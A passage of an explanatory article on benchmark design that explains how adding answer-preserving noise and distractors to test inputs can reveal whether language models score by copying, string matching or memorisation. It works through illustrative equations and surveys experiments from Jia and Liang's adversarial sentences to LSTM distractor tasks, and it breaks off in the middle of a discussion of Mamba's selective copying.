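# Adding noise to benchmark inputs to block copying and string matching by language models

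## Shortcuts in benchmarks and the idea of adding noise

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers, used to measure and compare artificial intelligence systems. Many current benchmarks test language models, which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) and answer questions by repeating such predictions. A model can often give the right answers on a benchmark without doing the task its designers intended. It may copy part of the input from a place where answers tend to appear, or choose whatever shares words with the question. One remedy is to add material to the input that leaves the correct answer unchanged but makes these shortcuts fail. Researchers have tried this on strings of symbols, logic puzzles, maths word problems and reading tests, under names such as "adversarial sentences", "irrelevant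 context" and "distractors".

### From score to ability

A benchmark score matters because of what people infer from it. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and described each in terms of a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the stored answer. Because the metric checks only the final answer, the score supports a claim about reasoning only if the problems require reasoning. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a score is evidence of the ability it stands for. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers in the review offered any evidence of construct validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*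 (2026) points out that researchers nevertheless often report benchmark results as if they were the same as general ability.

A model's benchmark score can rise much more than the ability it is meant to measure. In *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis*, Zhu, Tu and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA2-7B, a small and now old model, on data that included half of the GSM8K test questions, each repeated five times. Its GSM8K score rose from 18.5% to 80.0%, but nearly all of that gain came from memorisation. On a separate set of maths problems, its score rose only from 16.7% to 23.7%, and training on general instruction data without the test questions had already raised it to 21.0%.

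Memorising the test is one example of a shortcut, a way of getting the right answer on a benchmark without doing the task it exists to test. The term owes much to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which used it for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks and fail under harder conditions. In one of the paper's examples, rats learned to navigate a maze, apparently by telling apart subtle differences of colour, although rats have very poor colour vision. They were smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell. Adding noise to benchmark inputs uses the same method, which is to spoil the suspected shortcut, keep the rest of the task, and see whether the performance survives.

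### Copying, string matching and telltale words

A model that copies repeats part of the input, usually chosen by its position. If the answer to every question in a test is the final name in the passage, a model can score full marks by repeating that name. A model that matches strings picks an answer because some words or symbols in the input match those in the question. Asked who founded a museum in 1902, for example, it might look for "1902" in the text and return the nearest name. Sometimes a single word is enough to indicate the answer. Geirhos and colleagues cite BERT, an early language model, which did better than chance at finding the correct line of argument in one dataset by detecting the word "not".

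*JustLogic* (2025) measures how well string matching performs on the logic benchmark it introduces, also called JustLogic. Each item consists of a paragraph of premises and a statement, which the model must label true, false or uncertain. A true or false statement always repeats or negates a proposition from the paragraph, while an uncertain statement comes from elsewhere. A simple rule can therefore answer "uncertain" whenever the statement's words do not occur in the paragraph, and otherwise look for negating phrases to choose between true and false. This rule scored 71.8% without doing any logic, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and beat six of the ten language models in the comparison.

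A benchmark can contain a shortcut that a model doesn't use. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 51% accuracy on a ten-choice visual benchmark without the picture or the question, but adds that a model given the full question need not rely on the same cues. Testing whether it does requires items on which the shortcut and the real task lead to different answers, and some benchmarks already contain them. When the JustLogic researchers re-scored every model on only the items their rule got wrong, Llama3-70B fell from 64.6% to 49.1% and the much stronger GPT-5.5 from 88.8% to 83.2%, while human accuracy rose slightly. This suggests that more of the weaker model's score came from the shortcut. But the remaining items may also be harder for other reasons, so comparing the same item with and without a working shortcut would be a cleaner test.

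### Why copying is a live possibility in language models

Text often repeats itself, and training a model to predict text rewards it for exploiting this repetition. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, found that about 60% of tokens in a popular training corpus had already appeared within the preceding stretch of up to 4,000 tokens. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, used a stricter criterion. They counted only tokens that a model could predict by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and repeating whatever followed it. These made up 31.7% of the tokens in their training data.

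Language models develop attention heads that match and copy text. Attention heads are components that carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains the mechanism with the sequence ABCAB. A head in an early layer records at each token which token came before it, so the C carries the information "preceded by B". When the model reaches the second B, a later head uses this information to find the C and raises the probability of C as the next token. Researchers call the later head an induction head. It works regardless of what A, B and C mean.

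Şahin and colleagues also showed that copying can inflate a score. They tested a model on 34 tasks, with five worked examples in each prompt. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right answer often appears among the examples. When the researchers used only examples whose answers differed from the right one, the model's average accuracy fell from 20.6% to 15.1%. The accuracy of a twin model, trained without reward for predicting copyable tokens, rose from 19.5% to 22.1%, so the new examples were evidently not harder in themselves. However, a model that tends to avoid repetition may also have benefited from the change.

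In ordinary tests, copying a similar example and applying the rule behind it usually produce the same answer. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built prompts in which the two produce different answers. Each prompt defines word endings for an invented language, say "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. The model then sees that one big "zud" is "zud-or-um" and has to give the form for many big "wugs". Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the ending of the nearest example gives "wug-or-um". Of 17 open-weight models, six strongly favoured the copied form, eight strongly favoured the correct one, and three fell in between. Size alone did not determine which form a model favoured. Pythia-12B copied, while Qwen3-1.7B, a newer model with about a seventh as many parameters, applied the definitions.

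Larger reasoning models also copy, in a different sense. In *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026), Fang, Shen and colleagues gave seven of them, including Claude Opus 4.5, long maths problems and examined the reasoning they wrote before answering. With inputs of 8,000 tokens, between 20% and 44% of all three-token sequences in that reasoning came straight from the prompt, and the share grew with input length. This is evidence of a strong habit but not yet of a shortcut, since anyone solving a word problem has to restate some of its facts. Models do not always copy reliably either, and *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) documents failures to reproduce strings of zeros and ones exactly. But a benchmark shortcut seldom requires that much precision, because repeating one name or number is usually enough.

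### Copying comes before its exceptions

Another reason for suspicion is the order in which a model learns things. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tested language models on unfinished sentences at several points during training. In a typical sentence, Mary and John go to a shop, and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right continuation is Mary, the name that occurs once, but a model that repeats the name it has seen most will continue with John.

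They used the Pythia models, whose developers released saved copies from many points in training. The version with 160 million parameters started near 50% accuracy when choosing between the two names, fell to 31.7% after 2,000 training steps, and later became nearly perfect. It kept getting better at predicting ordinary text during the dip. Nine more training runs, with different random seeds, data order or starting parameters, also fell below chance, to 27.7% on average.

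Dahiya and Blondin traced the dip to two processes that develop at different times. Early in training, a group of attention heads already pushed the model towards the repeated name. When the researchers swapped in another name where these heads read, the heads pushed the model towards that name instead, which is good evidence that they were copying. The head that later suppresses the repeated name was almost inactive at this stage, giving the second "John" less than 1% of its attention, compared with 93% at the end of training. Transplanting the fully trained version of this head into the early model closed between 35% and 68% of the gap to the fully trained model's preference, across three model sizes.

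They then stripped the problem down to three symbols. In an ordinary item all three differ and the answer is the last one:

[x, y, z] → z

In an exception the first symbol returns at the end, and the answer is the middle one:

[a, b, a] → b

Between 90% and 98% of the training items were ordinary. In all ten runs, small networks trained from scratch on this mixture went through a phase where they did worse than random guessing on the exceptions, because they kept giving the last symbol. The rarity of the exceptions seems to matter. In a related experiment that mixed sentences about repeated names into ordinary text, this dip in accuracy appeared when such sentences made up 5% or 15% of the training sequences, but not when they made up 30%.

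The three-symbol task shows test designers that a high score can hide a shortcut. If 95% of the test items are ordinary, a network that always repeats the last symbol scores 95%, and only the other 5% of items can reveal that it has missed half of the rule. It is uncertain how far this applies to today's large models, because the detailed account rests on three models of at most a billion parameters, all of which overcame the problem by the end of training.

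### What noise is

Exceptions of this kind have to exist in the task before a tester can use them. Noise offers a way to create a conflict between shortcut and task where there was none. Suppose the task is to name the smallest digit in a list and, through an oversight, the smallest digit stands second in every item. Given "7 2 9", a model can compare the digits and answer 2, or it can copy whatever stands second and answer 2. The score is the same either way. Now insert the letter n at irregular places and instruct the model to ignore it:

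7 n 2 n n 9

The smallest digit is still 2, but the second symbol is now n, so a model that copies the second symbol gets the item wrong. The n's are noise, which is material added to an input without changing the correct answer. A single piece of noise is called a distractor, and it can be a symbol, a statement or a whole document. The item "7 2 9" is the clean version, and the item with the n's is the noisy version. A model that first removes every n can still copy the second symbol, so noise has to meet certain conditions to block this shortcut.

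Noise can be extra symbols inside a string, as in *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026), where a model has to recover the word "perception" from a string that begins "p 8 e 9 r 5 c". Removing the digits is the entire task there, but only a first step in the toy example. Noise can also be blanks between symbols, as in "7 _ _ 2 _ 9", which carry no content and only shift the digits to new positions.

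Whole statements can also serve as distractors, and these are most useful against string matching. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) used a paragraph about American football and a question about which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, to which the answer is John Elway. They added the statement "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." It is not about Super Bowl XXXIII, but it shares much of the question's wording, and a system that had answered correctly now answered Jeff Dean.

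Unrelated text is the form of noise that adds the most length. Fang and colleagues used maths problems buried in long, irrelevant numerical descriptions, and Godey and Artzi hid a seven-digit number in neutral filler. The neutral filler makes the number harder to find, but it contains nothing that could be mistaken for the number, so a model can still locate it by matching strings.

### Noise controls and robustness tests

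Testers add noise to inputs for two purposes. A noise control is a noisy version of a test, used to check whether the score on the clean version came from a particular shortcut. The tester picks noise that should make that shortcut fail. A robustness test measures how well a model copes with messy input, such as typing errors, whatever method the model uses. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) describes a robustness test in which researchers corrupted more and more of the characters in news items and short texts labelled by sentiment, and recorded how accurately models classified them.

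In a robustness test, a drop in score shows how much the noise harms performance. In a noise control, a drop is a clue to how the model got its earlier score on clean inputs, but the tester still has to rule out that the noise confused the model. A model can also do well on one test and badly on the other. For example, string matching often still works when a few words are misspelt but fails when a competing statement repeats the question's wording.

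Jia and Liang similarly distinguished oversensitive models, which change their answers when the input changes but its meaning does not, from overstable models, which fail to react to differences that matter. An overstable model might, for example, ignore the difference between Super Bowl XXXIII and Champ Bowl XXXIV. Their added sentences targeted overstability, so their experiment was an early noise control, although they also described its results in terms of robustness.

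In machine learning, "noise" can also mean random numbers that researchers sometimes add to a network's weights (the values it has learned) or activations (the values it computes while processing an input). Dahiya and Blondin did a version of this when they overwrote the model's internal state at the second "John" with random values and left the sentence itself unchanged. This technique helps locate where in a network a piece of information matters, whereas adding noise to the input changes the test item and requires no access to the model's internals.

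## When added noise defeats a shortcut, and what a drop in score proves

A noise control produces a clean score and a noisy score, and a few simple equations show when the gap between them suggests a shortcut. The equations are illustrative and use invented scores, though several experiments are relevant to their assumptions.

### Two conditions on the noise

Let f be the task, so that f(x) is the correct answer to an item x. Let s be the shortcut, which gives the answer s(x), and let N be the procedure that adds the noise. The noise must be answer-preserving:

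f(N(x)) = f(x)

It must also push the shortcut down to chance, so that the shortcut is right no more often than a random guess:

P[s(N(x)) = f(x)] = chance

The n's in the smallest-digit task meet the first condition because they don't change the answer, wherever they appear. Inserting a 1 into "7 2 9" would change it, and a model that did the task correctly would then be scored as wrong under the old answer key. Whole sentences are riskier than symbols here because a distractor can be ambiguous, and a careful reader may think it is relevant.

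Noise that preserves the answer can still leave the shortcut working. If the tester puts all the n's after the 9, a model that copies the second symbol succeeds as often as before. Other noise makes a shortcut do worse than guessing. Jia and Liang's sentence about Jeff Dean gave string matching a wrong answer to find. Similarly, the exceptions in Dahiya and Blondin's three-symbol task led networks that repeated the last symbol to wrong answers. This kind of noise also makes errors informative, because a model that uses the suspected shortcut tends to give the planted answer rather than another wrong one.

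In a real model, nobody knows exactly what form the shortcut takes, so testers can misjudge what will break it. Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, gave two small language models correct worked solutions to GSM8K problems and had them write only the final answer. Adding a wrong number after the solution, one away from the right answer, cut accuracy from at least 98% to about 5%, because the models copied the wrong number. They copied it 88% to 89% of the time when it came in a phrase such as "the answer is", but when it stood alone, one model copied it 45% of the time and the other 26%. A tester who had added only bare numbers would have seriously underestimated the copying. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were more selective and copied new wrong numbers at most 30% of the time.

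### Random positions and copying

Suppose the relevant string has four different symbols. The tester spreads them over eight slots, keeping their order, and fills the other four slots with noise. The number of possible layouts is the number of ways to choose four slots out of eight:

8! / (4! × 4!) = 70

If all 70 layouts are equally likely, a rule that reads four fixed slots recovers the whole string only when the symbols are in those slots, which happens in 1 of 70 items on average (about 1.4%).

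The same noise is much less effective when the rule needs only one symbol. The first relevant symbol is in the first slot in 35 of the 70 layouts, so if the answer is always the first symbol, a model that copies the first slot is right half the time. If the answer is always the second symbol, the best slot to copy is the third, which is right in 20 layouts, or 29%. Adding enough noise to fill sixteen slots instead of eight lowers the success rate of copying the first slot from 50% to 25% when the answer is the first symbol.

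The noise positions also have to be unpredictable. If one n follows every digit, the second digit is always in the third slot, and a model that has seen a few such items can copy from there.

### Deleting the noise first

These calculations assume that the model applies its copying rule directly to the noisy string, but it could remove the noise first. In "n 7 n n 2 9", the second digit has moved to the fifth slot. Deleting every n restores "7 2 9", so copying the second symbol works again and the model doesn't have to compare the digits.

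Separate-alphabet noise leaves this loophole open. Its symbols never occur in the relevant material, so a fixed rule can delete them all. Such noise is common in synthetic tests. *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (2024) describes a recall task whose noise comes from a separate vocabulary. *Tasklets* (Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 small tasks for comparing neural network designs, uses the same arrangement.

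Networks can learn to ignore noise almost as if it had been deleted. *Contextual Position Encoding* (2024) introduces a way for a network to measure distance by counting only the tokens that matter. The researchers trained small networks to copy 256 symbols scattered among 256 blanks. A network that counts only the symbols can do this by repeatedly copying the one that lies 256 symbols back, wherever the blanks fall. The networks with the new method solved the task and the others in the comparison did not, so this ability may be limited to some designs. Copying was the purpose of this task, but on a reasoning benchmark the same ability would let a network keep using a copying shortcut despite the noise.

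Same-alphabet noise can close the loophole. In the smallest-digit task, the tester can add digits that are all larger than the answer, turning "7 2 9" into "7 8 5 2 9". No fixed rule can delete only the added digits, since an 8 or a 5 may belong to the original list in another item. A model that compares the digits still answers 2 without deleting anything.

### Why two scores are not enough

Let λ be the share of items that a model answers with the shortcut, and assume that the shortcut is always right on clean items. On the remaining items the model uses the real method, with accuracy a. Under noise the shortcut's accuracy falls to c. The real method now works only if the model filters correctly, which it does with probability d, and an item on which filtering fails counts as wrong. This gives:

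clean score = λ + (1 − λ)a

noisy score = λc + (1 − λ)ad

Suppose λ = 0.4, a = 0.6, c = 0 and d = 0.9. The clean score is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 76%. The noisy score is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9, or 32.4%.

A model that never uses the shortcut can get the same two scores. If its real method is right on 76% of clean items but it filters out noise correctly only about 42.6% of the time, its noisy score is 0.76 × 0.426, or about 32.4%. These scores therefore can't distinguish it from the first model, which gets 40 of its 76 points on clean items from the shortcut.

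Psychologists have long worked with equations of this form. *Extensions of multinomial processing tree models for continuous variables* (Gutkin and Heck, 2025) describes a family of models for cases where different mental processes can lead to the same response. *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* explains that such a model is identifiable if different values of its unknowns always predict different results. The model formed by the two equations above is not identifiable, because it has four unknowns and the tester has only two scores.

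Poor filtering is a realistic explanation for a drop in score, especially in small models. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) compared more and less demanding tests of the same abilities, including analogical reasoning and judgements of grammar. The more demanding tests gave lower scores, and the gap was widest for models with fewer parameters and less training data. Small models may therefore lose more under noise than large ones even if neither uses a shortcut. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) warns that a demand which is trivial for humans may not be trivial for a language model, so a tester can't assume that models filter noise easily because people do.

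Unusual input can also push a model towards one favourite answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight language models on natural language inference, where the model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows, contradicts the premise, or does neither. They deleted words instead of adding noise, but the problem is the same. When they removed all nouns from MNLI, a well-known dataset of this type, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the items, up from 52%. To compare models, they calculated the share of above-chance performance that each one kept:

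R = 100 × (changed score − chance) / (clean score − chance)

DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept only 22% by raw accuracy, but 49% after a correction for its constant preference for one answer over another. That preference accounted for more than a third of the apparent loss.

### Measuring the filtering separately

In a filter-only test, the model's only task is to remove the same noise. Given "n 7 n n 2 9", it has to return "7 2 9". This test distinguishes the two models in the invented example, where the one with the shortcut scores 90% and the one without it scores 43%.

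The result also allows an estimate of λ. A model with no shortcut should score d times its clean score on the noisy version. Subtracting the actual noisy score from this prediction leaves λ(d − c), so:

λ = (d × clean score − noisy score) / (d − c)

For the first model this gives (0.9 × 0.76 − 0.324) / 0.9, which is 0.4, the correct share. For the second it gives zero. The tester can find c by writing the suspected shortcut as a program and running it on the noisy items. Even with 200 separate items in each of the three tests, the 95% interval around 40% would run from roughly 30% to 50%.

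Suitable tests for filtering already exist, though most were designed for other purposes. One task in *Tasklets* is selective copying, in which a network must reproduce a sequence without its distractors, and *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* gives language models the separate task of removing inserted symbols. But Zuhri and colleagues trained a separate network for each task in *Tasklets*, so a score on selective copying does not measure how well the network trained on noisy recall can filter.

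Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) set a close precedent in *Reasoning or Reciting?* by changing the rules of 11 familiar tasks. For example, they asked GPT-4 and three other language models to add in base 9 instead of base 10. They also used a simpler check to test whether a model had understood the change. For arithmetic, the model had to name the next whole number in the new base. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did much worse on the altered tasks. Where a model failed the check, Wu and colleagues treated its failure to understand the change as another possible explanation for its lower score.

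Researchers can also supply the missing skill instead of measuring it. Two commentaries reported that GPT-3 and GPT-4 did badly on letter analogies when the problem used a shuffled alphabet, and concluded that the models depended on similarity to their training data. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that these problems also require counting, since the solver must find each letter's place in an unfamiliar order. They let GPT-4 run code, which it used only to look up these places, and its accuracy rose to about the human level. This is good evidence that the first drop did not measure analogical reasoning alone. The comparison was imperfect, though, because the version without code had to answer immediately, while the version with code usually reasoned step by step.

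If a changed task needs an extra skill, a tester has to measure that exact skill. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) includes checks on whether models can name the next letter of a shuffled alphabet. But half of the problems used by Webb and colleagues required working with letters two places apart, which is harder.

A model may find it harder to filter out noise while doing another task than to filter alone. Wu and colleagues give the example of naming a note of a familiar melody in an unusual key. A model may first recall the note in the original key and then transpose it, so the altered task has an extra step even for a model that knows both keys. Similarly, a model might remove noise from 90% of strings when that is its only task, but from far fewer when it must also reason about them. The estimate of λ would then be too high. It could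 instead be too low if a model ignores the noise easily but makes mistakes when writing out a long cleaned string.

A useful cross-check is a placebo change, which should affect neither the task nor the shortcut, such as putting all the n's after the last digit. If these n's are as hard to ignore as scattered ones, the first invented model scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9, or 72.4%. The gap between this and its noisy score of 32.4% equals the 40% of items that it answers by copying. Liu made a similar comparison by replacing the wrong number with filler text that contained no numbers. The filler lowered Llama-3.2-1B's score by less than one point but Qwen2.5-1.5B's by 22 points, so part of Qwen's 95-point drop came from the presence of extra text.

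Training a model briefly on noisy items can also help explain a drop in score. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) proposes training the model on a small number of the harder items and testing it again. If its score recovers, the original training data probably lacked variety; if not, the model probably has a deeper weakness. For noise controls, a recovery is ambiguous, because with separate-alphabet noise the model may have learned to delete the noise and keep using the shortcut.

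### When the model has something to fall back on

So far the model has kept using its shortcut after the shortcut stopped working. A more flexible model might copy when copying is possible and use the real method when it isn't. If the real method is right on 60% of all items and filtering works 90% of the time, this model scores 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%, on the noisy version. Its clean score is still 76%, so it loses 22 points, compared with almost 44 for the inflexible model.

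The formula for λ gives 16% for these scores, although the model used the shortcut on 40% of clean items. The 16% is instead the share of items that the model got right only because of the shortcut, since its clean score would have been 60% without it.

There is evidence that real models have such reserves. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) studied natural language inference datasets on which a model can score well by reading only part of the input. The researchers edited the context to create items that a model reading only that part must get wrong, and models given the full input still answered most of them correctly.

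The type of noise can affect whether a model uses the abilities it has. In another experiment, Liu kept the correct intermediate steps of each solution and replaced the final number with a wrong one. Qwen2.5-1.5B then answered only 7.6% of items correctly. When Liu cut the solution off before the final number, leaving nothing plausible to copy, its accuracy rose to 39.9%. Llama-3.2-1B improved from 8.4% to 18.3%. The models could sometimes complete the calculation, but did not when a number in the right place was available to copy. A distractor that offers a wrong answer to copy should therefore reveal more reliance on the shortcut than noise that only removes the right answer from its usual place.

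Other models have no alternative to the shortcut. In the experiments with invented word endings, Yang and colleagues trained a model with 360 million parameters while penalising the attention heads that favoured the copied ending. These heads almost stopped attending to that ending, but the model still never produced the correct form.

### Which inferences hold

Five invented models, all with the same clean score, show how differently the tests can turn out:

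| Model | Clean | Noisy | Filter-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut on 40% of items, no fallback | 76% | 32.4% | 90% |
| Shortcut on 40% of items, falls back on the real method | 76% | 54% | 90% |
| Shortcut on 40% of items, deletes the noise first | 76% | 68.4% | 90% |
| No shortcut, filters well | 76% | 68.4% | 90% |
| No shortcut, filters badly | 76% | 32.4% | 43% |

A drop in score alone proves only that the noise harms performance. If the filter-only score is high and the drop is much larger than that score predicts, a shortcut is the likely explanation, provided that filtering is not much harder within the full task and the tester has corrected for any answer the model favours. A drop that matches the prediction gives no reason to suspect a shortcut, but does not rule one out. The model that deletes the noise and then copies has the same three scores as the model that filters well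 and does the task. For the deleting model, c equals d, and the formula for λ becomes zero divided by zero.

An unchanged score can be stronger evidence than a drop. Subtracting the noisy score from the clean one gives:

drop = λ(1 − c) + (1 − λ)a(1 − d)

Neither part can be negative, so if the drop is zero, both parts are zero. Either the model did not use the shortcut (λ = 0) or the noise did not harm the shortcut (c = 1). If the tester knows that the noise breaks the shortcut, only the first possibility remains. The exception is a model with a near-perfect real method, which may use the shortcut on clean items and switch to the real method on noisy ones without losing score. In that case, its clean score was not misleading about its ability.

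This conclusion covers only the shortcuts that the noise breaks, since c differs for each shortcut. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis showed how much this matters with new natural language inference items that no model could have seen in training. Some items imitated the style of MNLI, in which words such as "not" often indicate a contradiction, and others avoided such cues. With all nouns deleted, the models kept 50% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the MNLI-style items and 37% to 57% on the others. With everything except nouns and verbs deleted, including the cues, the order reversed, and the models kept 42% to 59% on the MNLI-style items and 62% to 74% on the others. Deleting only the nouns would have made the models look fairly robust on MNLI-style items without revealing that the surviving cues were helping them. The absolute figures are less certain than the reversal, because a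 single volunteer checked most of the items.

A dataset can also pass a check for shortcuts and still contain a trivial one. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a version of an inference dataset in which a code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis revealed the answer, but only in combination. A model that read only one of the two sentences could do no better than chance, while a model that read both could score 100% without understanding either. They found a milder case in the original dataset. A model that read only the hypothesis scored 70.1%, and adding the last noun of the premise, which looks useless to a person, raised this to 74.6%.

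The same limit applies to the n's in the digit task. If scattering them at random leaves a model's score unchanged, the model was not copying from a fixed position, but it may have deleted the n's and then copied. If the answer were always the digit after a marker, such as a star, a model could find the star by string matching and skip any n's that followed it.

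## Experiments that train networks on noisy symbol sequences

Someone testing a finished language model has to guess which regularities, like the star in that example, the model has learned to use. Researchers who train a network from scratch on artificial sequences write the program that generates the sequences, so they know every regularity the network could exploit and can remove one at a time. Some of these experiments are nearly thirty years old, and researchers have more recently found ways around the noise that earlier designers relied on.

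### Predictable and random filler

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, introduced the LSTM, a type of recurrent network. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries information forward in an internal state of fixed size. Earlier recurrent networks struggled to connect events that lay far apart, because the error signals that adjust a network's weights tend to shrink exponentially on their way back through the sequence. An LSTM keeps information in memory cells, whose stored value s changes only as far as a gate allows. Slightly simplified, the rule is:

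s(t) = s(t − 1) + gate(t) × input(t)

The network learns to compute the gate, which lies between 0 and 1. While the gate is near 0, new symbols barely change the stored value.

Their second experiment tests this ability with three tasks. Task 2a has only two training sequences. One begins and ends with x, the other begins and ends with y, and both have the same 99 symbols in between, in the same order. The network has to predict every next symbol, and the last one is hard because it depends on the first, 100 steps earlier.

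The two standard training methods of the time never solved this task. One of them, real-time recurrent learning, succeeded in up to 78% of runs when the gap was only four steps, but in none when it was ten. A rival method, the neural sequence chunker, succeeded in a third of its runs at 100 steps, and LSTM succeeded in all 18. LSTM was also faster, needing 5,040 training sequences on average, compared with 32,400 in the chunker's successful runs.

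The chunker's successes came from the fixed filler. It compresses a sequence by leaving out whatever it can predict, and after some training it can predict all 99 symbols in the middle. This leaves the x or y at the start almost next to the x or y at the end, which is a shortcut if the task is meant to test memory over a long stretch of input.

Task 2b draws the 99 middle symbols at random for every sequence, which leaves the chunker nothing to compress. The chunker now failed, as did the two standard methods. LSTM again solved every run, after 5,680 sequences on average, 13% more than in Task 2a. This small increase shows that the random filler did not make the task much harder for a network that could retain a symbol, which helps to explain the chunker's failure. The criterion for success also changed slightly, from accurate predictions throughout the sequence to an accurate last prediction,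 because random filler cannot be predicted.

### A thousand distractors

In Task 2c, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber added more noise and already called its elements "distractor symbols". Each sequence starts with b, followed by x or y, and then by a long run of random distractors. The symbol e marks the end of the run, and the network must then repeat the x or y. A very short example would be:

b y a₃ a₁ a₇ a₃ e → y

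The real sequences contain a minimum number of distractors, up to 1,000. Once it reaches that minimum, the program adds another distractor with probability 9/10 or ends the run with probability 1/10, so the network can't predict when it will have to answer. On average, nine more distractors follow the minimum. In the longest sequences, the noise density is over 99%.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber ran 20 trials for each setting and recorded how many training sequences LSTM needed on average:

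| Minimum number of distractors | Different distractor symbols | Average appearances of each | Training sequences needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 1 | 30,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 31,000 |
| 200 | 200 | 1 | 33,000 |
| 500 | 500 | 1 | 38,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 49,000 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 2 | 49,000 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 5 | 75,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 135,000 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 203,000 |

Making the run of noise twenty times longer increased the training needed by only 63%, as long as the number of different distractor symbols grew with it. With the length held fixed, using 50 different distractors instead of 1,000 more than quadrupled the training needed. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber attributed this to frequent symbols, which make the network's weights oscillate during training. However, the networks with fewer distractors were also much smaller, with 364 weights instead of 6,064, so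 symbol frequency was not the only difference. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber gave no figures for rival methods on this task because those methods had already failed at much shorter lags.

Task 2c is a hard test of memory but an easy test of filtering. It uses separate-alphabet noise, in which x and y never occur among the distractors, so a gate that opens only for x and y is enough to filter the distractors out. The relevant symbol also always comes second in the sequence.

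Other experiments in the paper relax both conditions. In one, two relevant symbols, each an X or a Y, appear at varying places among random letters, and the network must report them in order. LSTM learned this from about 31,000 sequences. In another, every element is a number with a marker, and the network must add the two numbers whose marker is 1. The unmarked numbers come from the same range, so only the marker distinguishes them. With sequences of at least 1,000 elements, LSTM needed 853,000 training sequences on average and then got one of 2,560 test sequences wrong. This filtering is much harder than in Task 2c, although the marker still identifies the relevant numbers.

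### Random weight guessing

A noisy task can look difficult but be trivial. In the 1990s, several research groups compared their learning methods on the "2-sequence problem", in which a network reads a long series of numbers and assigns it to one of two classes. In its simplest form, only the first number matters. It is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the rest are random numbers scattered around zero. The problem seems to test learning over long gaps because the network has to remember the first number until the end.

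Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, in *LSTM Can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems*, tried to solve this problem by guessing a network's weights instead of training it. They drew random weights between −100 and 100, tested the network on 100 sequences of 500 to 600 numbers, and drew new weights if it made a mistake. One network design needed 718 guesses on average, another needed 1,247, and a third, with only three adjustable weights, needed 22. The networks they found also correctly classified all 100 sequences in a separate test set.

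The published methods had done worse on easier versions. The best of six methods tested by Bengio and colleagues needed 6,400 sequence presentations on sequences of only 50 to 100 numbers, and still had a final classification error of 0.06. A guess can take more work than a presentation, since a good guess has to pass all 100 training sequences. Guessing also did well on other benchmarks. It took about 2,900 guesses to find a network that could tell whether a sequence of several hundred elements contained an odd or even number of 1s, and 250 with a more sparsely connected design. One earlier method had needed about 810,000 trials on sequences of 25 to 50 elements.

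Even LSTM took longer than random weight guessing to solve the 2-sequence problem. With sequences of about 100 numbers, LSTM needed more than 58,000 training sequences before it classified a random test set without error.

The networks found by guessing weights did solve the task, rather than using a shortcut on individual items. But the benchmark was meant to compare learning methods, and a method that learned nothing could win. In *Bridging Long Time Lags by Weight Guessing and "Long Short Term Memory"*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber concluded that the result cast doubt on either the earlier methods or the problems chosen to test them. They recommended tasks that few of the possible weight settings can solve, because a solution needs many weights or very precise ones. For example, they changed the 2-sequence problem so that the network had to learn exact outputs of 0.2 and 0.8 from noisy training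 targets, and guessing could no longer solve it quickly.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber mention a comment from Yoshua Bengio, who co-developed the earlier methods, that guessing might work less well with other kinds of noise or other ways of representing the input. The noise in the 2-sequence problem was fairly weak, with a typical size of about 0.45, compared with 1 for the relevant number. A designer can check the effect of a given type of noise by running the crudest available method on both the noisy and clean versions.

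### Copying by the clock

The best-known recent test of this type is selective copying. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, used it to explain a weakness of state space models, a family of networks that process long sequences more cheaply than the attention mechanism behind most language models. A state space model updates its internal state h with each input x and computes an output y from it:

h(t) = A h(t − 1) + B x(t)

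y(t) = C h(t)

In older models of this family, such as S4, the values of A, B and C are the same at every step, which makes the model time-invariant. Substituting the first equation into the second repeatedly gives:

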